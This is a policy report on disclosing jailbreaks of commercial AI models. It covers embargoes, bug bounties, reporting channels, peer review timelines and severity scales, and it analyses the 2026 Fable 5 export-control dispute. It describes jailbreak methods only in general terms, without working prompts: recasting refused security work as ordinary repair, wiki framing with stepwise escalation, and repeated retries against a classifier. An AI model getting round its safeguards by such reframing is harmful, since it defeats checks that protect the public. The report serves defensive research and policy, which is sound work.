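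Readers of the Time Bandit notice don't have to rely on the finder's word that the attack worked, which is an advantage of using a coordinator. But they learn much less about the patch. CERT/CC states that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but doesn't explain how or give a date. It quotes a general statement from OpenAI about safety and lists the company's status as "Unknown". Someone who tried the jailbreak in February 2025 and failed would have had good reason to suspect a patch, but no way to find out how broad it was.

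Other embargoes have lasted much longer. Mozilla founded 0DIN in 2024 to pay researchers for finding flaws in AI models, and its public entries give the dates of disclosure and publication. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Wiki Framing and Stepwise Escalation" Tactic* was disclosed on 13 March 2025 and published on 6 August 2025, 146 days later. The entry lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the affected models, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. Someone evidently updated the list after publication, so it doesn't show which models were vulnerable in March.

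By the time an embargo ends, the developer may have patched the attack, leaving outsiders unable to check the finding. When Mozilla's Marco Figueroa published a different ChatGPT jailbreak through 0DIN, the trade publication SecurityWeek tried it. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak*, it didn't work, and the journalists concluded that OpenAI had patched it. This was good for users, but the journalists couldn't confirm the original finding.

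A fixed embargo can also be too long or too short. If a company patches its only affected product on day 10 of a 90-day embargo, the other 80 days protect few people and delay research. Ending the embargo at the patch or on day 90, whichever comes first, would avoid that delay, provided that the company tells the researchers when it has finished the patch. Ninety days is too short if the company needs six months to deal with the whole class of attacks.

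Researchers can also publish their results but withhold the prompts. Barton-Cooper did this in 2026 with the jailbreak he had started reporting the previous September. He published success rates for 23 models and offered developers and government institutes a fuller private report. Policymakers and users could learn which models were vulnerable without getting a working prompt. He still worried that a general description might help someone rebuild the attack, and that naming the weakest models would direct attackers to them.

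Without the prompts, readers can't check the result. They can't run the attack on another model, test whether a patch covers it, or see whether the prompt changed the meaning of the requests. Showing the prompts to reviewers in confidence would help them assess the paper, but it wouldn't help with later research. 0DIN also publishes only a summary, but it sells customers the full prompts, variants and early access. A company can use these to test its own products, but an academic who wants to check the finding may have to pay.

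Finally, researchers can sign a non-disclosure agreement and join a private bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied its agreement to all prompts, responses, findings and communications.

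There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon could still work on other companies' models after the first company has blocked it, and the model's answer would stay dangerous even if every company blocked the prompt. Payment may also attract people who would otherwise sell a jailbreak, a risk that Anthropic has raised. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency and UK AISI thought such programmes could be useful.

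These reasons don't justify keeping an attack's success secret forever. The agreements also leave it unclear whether the finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If not, the agreement protects the first company's reputation but leaves the second company's users exposed. The terms deter some testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its flaws, especially when they may not be paid.

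Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements. Companies could keep full prompts and harmful responses secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected companies immediately. For a dangerous universal jailbreak, such an agreement looks better than any of the five choices alone. If an attack extracts nothing harmful, giving the developer a few weeks' notice and then publishing in full should be enough, and it gives other researchers far more detail to build on.

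### Where researchers can send a report

A researcher can coordinate with a company only if someone there accepts the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading developers' reporting channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete one for jailbreaks.

| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for universal biology jailbreaks | Application and non-disclosure agreement; $50,000 reward |
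| Anthropic (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Private bounty | Acceptance and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Open programme for Fable 5 | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement; the date of publication is coordinated with Anthropic |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |
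| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks outside the disclosure programme |

OpenAI's own announcements mostly match this account. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its private programme as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the programme that OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July covers only biology. OpenAI turned a temporary contest into an ongoing programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. In the original contest, a participant had to find one prompt that made the model answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Since 27 July, only GPT-5.6 has been in scope, although OpenAI has said that it will tell participants about later changes.

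OpenAI also runs a public safety programme. At its launch in March, the company put jailbreaks out of scope but said it might reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher with a serious chemical-weapons jailbreak could try this route but wouldn't know in advance whether OpenAI would accept the report.

Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open. Anthropic confirms researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part, publish after agreeing the timing, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. They think Anthropic opened the programme because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended. Whatever the reason, Anthropic evidently considers open reporting workable for one dangerous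 subject. It may have better grounds for secrecy about biological weapons, because a leaked answer can't be patched. That would justify withholding prompts and answers, but not every mention of a fixed jailbreak.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme because, Google says, fixing them takes long-term work. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company still encourages people to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting channels inside Google's products. They received no acknowledgement after using the first, a thumbs-down button with a few labels. The second was a form for reporting unlawful content, which Google warned didn't guarantee any action.

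Google's reason could justify not paying for each new jailbreak, since rewarding hundreds of variants of one weakness might cost a lot and teach the company little. But it doesn't justify having no suitable place to report a dangerous one. The feedback button collects complaints about single responses, but a person reporting a universal jailbreak needs to explain the method. That information would help even a long-term project to fix the weakness.

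It is also unclear what Google's programme covers. SecurityWeek reports that it excludes prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Longpre and colleagues found that it covers three of Google's four categories of prompt attack, with content violations sent elsewhere. The rules may have changed, or the two sources may be using the terms differently, but a researcher would still find it hard to tell where to send a report.

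Companies may have legal reasons not to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the records could later help someone sue for negligence. This could explain some of the silence, but so could a small safety team or a neglected inbox. Personal contacts help only to a degree. FAR.AI tests models for several developers, and Gleave says these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

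FLARE-AI is an open-source tool meant to make reporting easier. Longpre and colleagues built it after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Three of the systems allowed anonymous reports and nine allowed public disclosure. The number of questions ranged from seven on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by the research organisation MITRE.

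With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form with only six required fields. The tool then produces a standard report to download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, including CERT/CC. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name, but the developers the team consulted also wanted to know its version and how the researcher had accessed it, which reviewers would need to know later too.

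The tool can't make a company read the reports it delivers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool a concrete first step towards an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies at once, set a limited embargo and publish how long each took to fix its model. Published repair times would put some pressure on companies that ignore reports. They would also give researchers a date for each patch.

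### A 90-day embargo on a conference calendar

The 2026 dates for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, show how an embargo and peer review overlap. Suppose a team reports an attack to one developer on 6 May, the day it submits its paper, and agrees to a 90-day embargo. The developer patches the attack three weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the report | What happens | What the team can test |
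|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 0 | The team submits the paper and reports the attack | The original system |
| 27 May | 21 | The developer patches the attack (assumed) | The patched system |
| 22 July | 77 | The team receives its reviews | The patched system; saved responses; open-weight models |
| 27 July to 3 August | 82 to 89 | The team and reviewers discuss the paper | The same |
| 4 August | 90 | The embargo ends | The same, now with open help from other researchers |
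| 24 September | 141 | NeurIPS announces its decisions | The patched system or its successor |
| 6 November | 184 | The team submits the final version | The patched system or its successor; newly developed variants |
| 6 December | 214 | The conference opens | Whatever the developer is serving by then |

At submission, the team can still run any experiment on the system it attacked. By the time the reviews arrive, it has been unable to do so for eight weeks. Suppose a reviewer asks how often the model complies with the same requests without the jailbreak. If the team didn't measure this before the patch on 27 May, it can only measure it on the patched system, which may refuse more often. If the reviewer thinks the judge was too lenient, the team can still give its saved responses to a stricter judge.

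The team could test the attack on an old snapshot of the model that the patch doesn't cover, if there is one, or on an open-weight model. Success on an open-weight model would show that the method works in general, but not that it worked on the commercial product in May.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, authors can include new results in their replies but can't upload a revised paper, and reviewers base their recommendations on the original submission. Authors can therefore use a retest in July to answer a reviewer's question, but not to replace an experiment that the paper needed from the start. Before reporting the attack, the team should run the tests that reviewers are most likely to request: repeated attempts, unaltered requests and a few rewordings.

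With these dates, the embargo ends the day after the team's last chance to answer reviewers, so during the discussion the team can't publish the method or openly ask another group to reproduce it. Reviewers must rely on the paper and any evidence the team gives them in confidence. By the final version, the embargo has been over for 94 days, and the team can name the product, add a dated retest and report whether new variants get through. The final paper can therefore include evidence about the patch that no reviewer saw.

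A 45-day embargo, like the one for Time Bandit, would end on 20 June, and the team could publish a preprint a month before the reviews arrived. A 146-day embargo, like the one in the 0DIN entry, would run until 29 September, five days after the decisions. NeurIPS makes the reviews and discussions of accepted papers public, so a team with such a long embargo would have to keep sensitive details out of its replies or agree with the developer on what it may include.

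The team could also report the attack on 5 February, 90 days before the deadline. It would then be free to publish on the day it submitted the paper, but the developer would probably have patched the attack before the team finished writing. This works well if the team completes its main experiments before it reports the attack.

A conference deadline is a poor reason to delay reporting a dangerous attack. If a team finds an attack in January and waits until May to report it, users are exposed for four extra months. With preparation, the team could collect most of the evidence in a week, as Wei and colleagues did.

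Submitting a paper for peer review discloses its findings, even though reviewers promise to keep submissions confidential. A team in a private bounty programme with terms as broad as OpenAI's or Anthropic's would therefore need the company's consent before submitting. The team should ask about peer review before signing the terms.

### What can go wrong

A developer may patch an attack in the middle of an experiment. Suppose a team tests 100 requests in one week and another 100 in the next, and the developer patches the model over the weekend. If the attack works 80% of the time before the patch and 10% afterwards, the team will measure a success rate of 45%, which is wrong for both versions of the model. If the team tests one attack in the first week and another in the second, it may wrongly conclude that the first attack is better.

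The team can reduce this risk by testing all its attacks in a random order and recording the time of each request. It can also send the same 20 jailbreak prompts every day. If about 16 work each day and then only two do, something has changed, and the team can report the earlier and later results separately. Such a large drop is easy to detect with 20 prompts, but a fall from 80% to 70% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Sending known attacks every day also gives the developer more chances to notice them and patch the model sooner.

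When an attack affects several companies, they are unlikely to patch it on the same day. Suppose one company finishes in a week, another takes ten weeks and a third never replies. Publishing after the first patch exposes users of the other two products. Waiting for all three lets the company that ignored the report delay publication forever. Giving all three the same deadline prevents this, but the researchers may still need to withhold the prompts if the third company's model remains vulnerable.

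Different patch dates can also bias a comparison between models. If the team reports the attack to one company while it is still testing another's model, the first company's model may look more secure only because the company was warned. The team should finish testing every model, then notify all the companies at once. If the attack is too dangerous to leave unreported that long, the team should report it first and state that the models it tested afterward may already have changed.

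Researchers may also lose access to the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to obtain harmful responses violates developers' usage policies. Many companies promise not to punish good-faith security research, but they often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so the promise may not apply. If a company suspends a team's account during the review period, the team can't run the tests that a reviewer requests, even if the attack still works. The team should save every response on its own computers and, where possible, get written permission for the tests.

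A restriction on one account can also look like a patch. If a company applies stricter filters to an account after many suspicious requests, the attack may stop working for the researchers but still work for everyone else. A colleague with separate, authorised access could check by running a few of the same tests. Opening new accounts to get around a suspension is a bad idea because OpenAI's safety programme treats ways of evading suspensions as flaws themselves.

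Finally, reporting an attack can reveal who wrote a paper under anonymous review, because public notices usually credit the finder. CERT/CC credited Dave Kuszmar for Time Bandit, and 0DIN credited Mike Takahashi for the jailbreak it published in August 2025. If a notice like this appears in June, a NeurIPS reviewer who follows security news may recognise the attack in an anonymous submission. NeurIPS tolerates some accidental identification. It allows preprints that name their authors and tells reviewers not to look for them, but it may treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a violation.

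The private report can also reveal the authors' identities to a reviewer. NeurIPS bases its conflict-of-interest rules on reviewers' ties to the authors and their institutions, so an employee of the company whose model the team attacked isn't automatically excluded from reviewing the paper. They may have read the team's report in May and could recognise the paper in June. The team can't prevent this completely, but it can leave report numbers and correspondence out of the submission, tell the conference organisers privately which company received the report, and ask the company and any coordinator not to publish the team's names before the decisions on 24 September.

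## The Fable 5 report of June 2026 and the scoring of severity

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest models three days after release because US officials had learned of a jailbreak and restricted who could use the models. Almost nobody outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read the report on the attack. Both sides accepted that the model had produced the reported output but disagreed about how dangerous it was.

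### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials acted the next day, so Anthropic had very little time to deal with the private report first.

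| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
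| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new safety classifier |

The account of the 1 p.m. call comes from an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

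According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls after they ended but didn't define what would justify doing so.

### The case for acting and the case against

Officials treated the report as credible and urgent. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic didn't take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. The outlet also reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything.

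The government may have had evidence beyond Amazon's account. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that on calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, officials cited a review of Amazon's findings by the National Security Agency (NSA) as "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such assessments, and said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Without seeing the assessments, outsiders can't tell whether anyone in government ran the attack before 12 June or only read Amazon's account of it.

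Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone, by withdrawing models over findings like this, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

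Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request for a security review but complied when they presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this everyday defensive work and says it "is not a guardrail bypass".

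The technique was a jailbreak by the usual definition, since Fable did work that its safeguards had just blocked when it was described differently. But a real jailbreak can be harmless. Anthropic says this one only got through requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. Moussouris's argument is best read as a claim that the output was not dangerous, which could be true even if Amazon found a real gap.

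Moussouris was well qualified to judge, having worked on international standards for vulnerability disclosure, but Anthropic had chosen her, so even a good review was unlikely to settle the dispute. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source says the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat".

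Dozens of security professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. They use other models at work, so their letter is useful evidence about what those models can do, but not about what Amazon found.

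Moussouris's review also may not cover everything officials had heard. Axios reports that at least five other companies called the administration on 11 and 12 June, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Her review covers the main evidence if those companies were repeating Amazon's finding, but not if they had found different attacks.

The jailbreak may also have mattered less to the decision than the public argument suggested. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, after a disagreement over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. The administration and Anthropic had also fought publicly over military uses of Anthropic's models. If officials already wanted to restrict the models for other reasons, a better assessment of the jailbreak might not have prevented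 the order.

### What weaker models could find

During the suspension, Anthropic tested its claim about other models more thoroughly. It reports that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write such code too. The eight models it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

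This is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about what the technique could obtain from harder code. A test that contains only flaws a small model can find can't measure the advantage of a far more capable model. Some of the flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included them.

A better test would use unpublished flaws ranging from easy to very hard. Suppose Mythos finds 60 out of 100 such flaws and the best of the weaker public models finds 20. If Fable finds about 20 with the jailbreak, the jailbreak gives an attacker little that the weaker model doesn't. If it finds 55, the jailbreak unlocks most of the capability that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. Testers would also need Fable's score without the jailbreak, to see how much of that capability was already available.

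Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. That may be right, but the comparison it describes used the flaws in Amazon's report, and a test on those flaws could not have revealed such a capability. So officials who worried about the worst the technique might do and experts who looked at what it had done could both be reading the evidence correctly.

### What the new classifier changed

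Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it trained a new safety classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested or how much they differed. This matters more than usual because the technique consisted largely of describing the same work in different terms. If the test cases were close copies of Amazon's requests, the 99% figure shows that the classifier recognises that description but is little evidence that it would recognise others. As with any patch, someone would have to develop new variants against the updated system to find out.

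Even for the reported technique, a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can let more than 1% of attackers through if they try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, although the answer might be useless.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request, a user who tries Amazon's technique on similar code may still get the answer from Opus. The patch would then matter mainly for flaws that only the stronger model can find.

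CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the update, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its announcement. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so if its researchers did consider the original safeguards that strong, their view would have been useful on 12 June.

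Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported technique, but with the side effect she had expected. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the organisations most in need of help will suffer most, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid receiving a similar order. She gives no measurements either, so it remains unknown how much the change hinders defenders.

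### Anthropic's severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it worked on with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic hoped developers and governments would use the scale to discuss findings in the same terms. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

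| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
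| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

An assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the assessment stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one extremely dangerous result, or if it is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness.

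Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example for each end of the severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a prompt that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In two versions of the example, a jailbreak leads a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool can find it. Anthropic rates these as severe. In the third version, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, and the rating drops to CJS-0 "because the baseline moved". Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

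A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, much as a success rate needs a model version and a judge. The rating may fall without any patch because other companies release better models, even though the help an attacker gets is no less harmful. Anthropic's scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger, but a government may also want to know the total danger.

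Publishing an attack can also raise its rating, because an attack scores zero for discoverability while its finder keeps it secret and gets the full score once the prompt is online. A company could cite the higher score as a reason for a longer embargo. But the four criteria don't include whether a patch already stops the attack, so a high score alone wouldn't show that publication was still dangerous.

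On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0 on the scale, since weaker models did the same work. Someone who thought the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities would score it high for capability gain and continue to the other three criteria. With the scale, officials and Anthropic would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed the test on harder flaws to resolve the disagreement.

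### Objections and a rival proposal

Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale but warns against repeating the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or how important the affected machine was. The federal government has since replaced that approach with one that considers these factors. Anthropic's criteria have a similar gap, because a jailbreak could get the same rating whether it works on a customer service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers.

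Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being assessed are writing the scale. Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that project, but the objection is sound. Capability gain is the criterion that can end an assessment, and a developer has an interest in finding that other models already do the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale would move the work from one company to an industry body, which only partly addresses the concern.

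CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It addressed them to the US government and did not limit them to cybersecurity.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain over existing tools | "Unlocks": how dangerous the content is and whether it is already available |
| How widely does the attack work? | Breadth, across targets and tasks in cybersecurity | "Universality": from one prompt to several domains |
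| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate criterion | "Depth": from one exchange to a long-running agent |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis, though "diffusion" partly covers it |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | "Diffusion": from one expert team to a published prompt |
| How do the scores combine? | Their sum sets a minimum level | No formula |

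Depth is the most useful of CNAS's additions. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. An attacker who needs a model to work through a whole network gains much less from the single-exchange jailbreak than from the extended one. Anthropic's breadth criterion partly covers depth, since a broad technique is more likely to work at every step, but an attack could work on many short tasks and still fail on a long one.

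Anthropic's scale is easier to apply consistently because it assigns numbers and adds them up. But a technique that improves an attacker's abilities only slightly can still get a high score by being public and easy to use. CNAS avoids this by leaving the overall judgement to officials, though they could weigh the axes differently from one case to the next.

Neither proposal scores how many companies' models are vulnerable. An earlier framework, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, rates an attack as more severe if it works on more models and across more vendors. On Anthropic's scale, working on many models could lower an attack's rating, because a capability that many models offer is not much of a gain. The draft doesn't make clear whether another model counts as an existing tool if it must also be jailbroken.

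Both also omit how useful the behaviour is to defenders, which was the main point of Moussouris's objection, and how strong the evidence is. A finding that three laboratories have reproduced could receive the same score as one that officials heard about by telephone.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, an academic proposal from July 2026, grades attacks on AI agents by the worst action the agent took. The grades run from completing only the user's harmless request to a chain of actions such as sending private data outside and then deleting the record. A program works out the grade from the agent's logs, so others with the same logs can check it and should get the same result. In one test, attacks on a defended agent had a success rate of zero by the usual measure, but the agent still took an action that reached data or systems outside its task. A similar method could have established what Fable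 did in Amazon's tests, but officials were worried about what the technique might do with harder code, which the method could not have graded.

### What reviewers could have done in 18 days

Ordinary peer review would have been far too slow. Authors wait 77 days for their first reviews under the NeurIPS 2026 calendar, while the government acted within about a day of Jassy's call. Outside reviewers also couldn't have reproduced the attack during the suspension, because they had no access to Fable. The model returned on 1 July with the new classifier, so the system that Amazon attacked was available to the public for only three days.

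A good reviewer would still have asked for evidence missing from the public argument. This includes a reproduction by people who worked for neither Amazon nor Anthropic, with a count of how often the technique failed, and a comparison with other models on both difficult and easy flaws. Reviewers could also ask for results on plain requests, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* pairs with every jailbreak prompt.

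Reviewers would also have asked the researchers which attackers they were worried about. A beginner who can't find flaws without help gains something even from a technique that exposes only simple ones. A foreign intelligence service has its own experts and other models, so it would benefit only if the technique unlocked abilities that those experts and models lacked. Lutnick's order named military intelligence users, but a small public model could find the flaws in the report. Naming the attackers would have exposed this mismatch, and might have led officials to drop the concern or produce better evidence for it.

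There was enough time to do some of this work. Moussouris published an assessment within three days of the order, and Anthropic compared at least eight models in just over two weeks. Three or four experts, some chosen by the government and some by Anthropic, could have read Amazon's report in confidence over the same weekend. With Anthropic's help, they could have run the technique on the original system, which CAISI evidently tested before the controls ended.

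CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do such work routinely, through a standing process. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models and decide what the public can safely know. This resembles the clearinghouse that outside testers have proposed, except that the government would run it. If the NSA did favour export controls before Fable's release, it would have been a poor sole judge of Amazon's report, and the process would need people from outside the government.

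Reviewers could have told officials within a few days whether the attack worked, how reliably, and what it produced that a weaker model could not. It would still have been up to officials to judge how likely a hostile state was to use the technique, which depends on intelligence that reviewers don't see, and to decide how much risk justified taking a model away from everyone who used it, including defenders. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner's argument that such decisions should follow "clear rules and consistent standards".

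## How conferences and reviewers treat attacks that no longer work

Six major conferences publish research on attacks against AI models, and none of them appears to have a rule for a target that the developer has patched. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML cover machine learning, while USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and ACM CCS cover computer security. They do have rules on when to tell the developer, what evidence to give reviewers and what authors may add during review. A team whose target has changed has to work out how to handle the patch from these rules, and following one can make it harder to follow another.

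### What the written rules require

The security conferences state their requirements in their calls for papers, which include USENIX Security's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* and the IEEE S&P call for 2027. The machine-learning conferences state theirs across author guides and ethics codes, including ICML's *Research Ethics*.

| Conference | Telling the developer | Ethics discussion | Code, data and prompts | New results during review |
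|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors should follow the system owner's procedure | Part of a required checklist | Enough information to reproduce the results | Allowed in the written response |
| ICLR 2027 | General duty to inform anyone who may deploy the system | Recommended | Recommended | Allowed in a revised paper |
| ICML 2026 | No rule of its own | Expected if the work carries direct risks | Encouraged, and counts in the decision | No revised paper until after acceptance |
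| USENIX Security 2027 | Allowed during review | Strongly encouraged | Appendix required | Small changes after acceptance |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required by the rebuttal deadline | Required | Strongly encouraged | Only what reviewers request |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Discussed in the ethics appendix | Required for work on real-world vulnerabilities | Appendix required | Minor experiments, if reviewers ask for a minor revision |

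IEEE S&P has the firmest deadline for disclosure. It strongly recommends that authors tell the vendor before they submit, and requires them to do so by the time they answer the reviews. The chairs grant more time only in exceptional cases. Authors who haven't told the vendor by submission must explain why and describe their plan for disclosure. The conference doesn't accept papers conditionally, so reviewers can count a missing disclosure as a reason to reject.

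When a conference requires authors to disclose an attack to the developer, the developer will usually know about it before the reviewers decide on the paper, and may already have patched it. It would be unfair for reviewers to mark the paper down because the attack no longer works, since the conference required the disclosure that led to the patch.

NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedure of whoever owns the system. This works well for software companies with a published policy, but less well for jailbreaks, because several leading AI developers have no suitable channel for reporting them and some private bounties restrict publication. NeurIPS doesn't spell out what to do in these cases. The sensible reading is that authors should tell the company through whatever channel exists and give it reasonable time to respond.

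ICLR last reviewed its code of ethics in August 2020, more than two years before the first ChatGPT jailbreaks. The code asks researchers to report a system's problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy the system, but sets no deadline. For a jailbreak of a commercial model, those parties could include the company that trained the model and the many businesses that build products on it.

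ICML refers authors to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion and lists terms of use among the legal matters that reviewers can flag. Trying to obtain harmful answers generally violates a developer's usage policy, so a reviewer could flag an ordinary jailbreak paper even if the developer had thanked the team for reporting the jailbreak.

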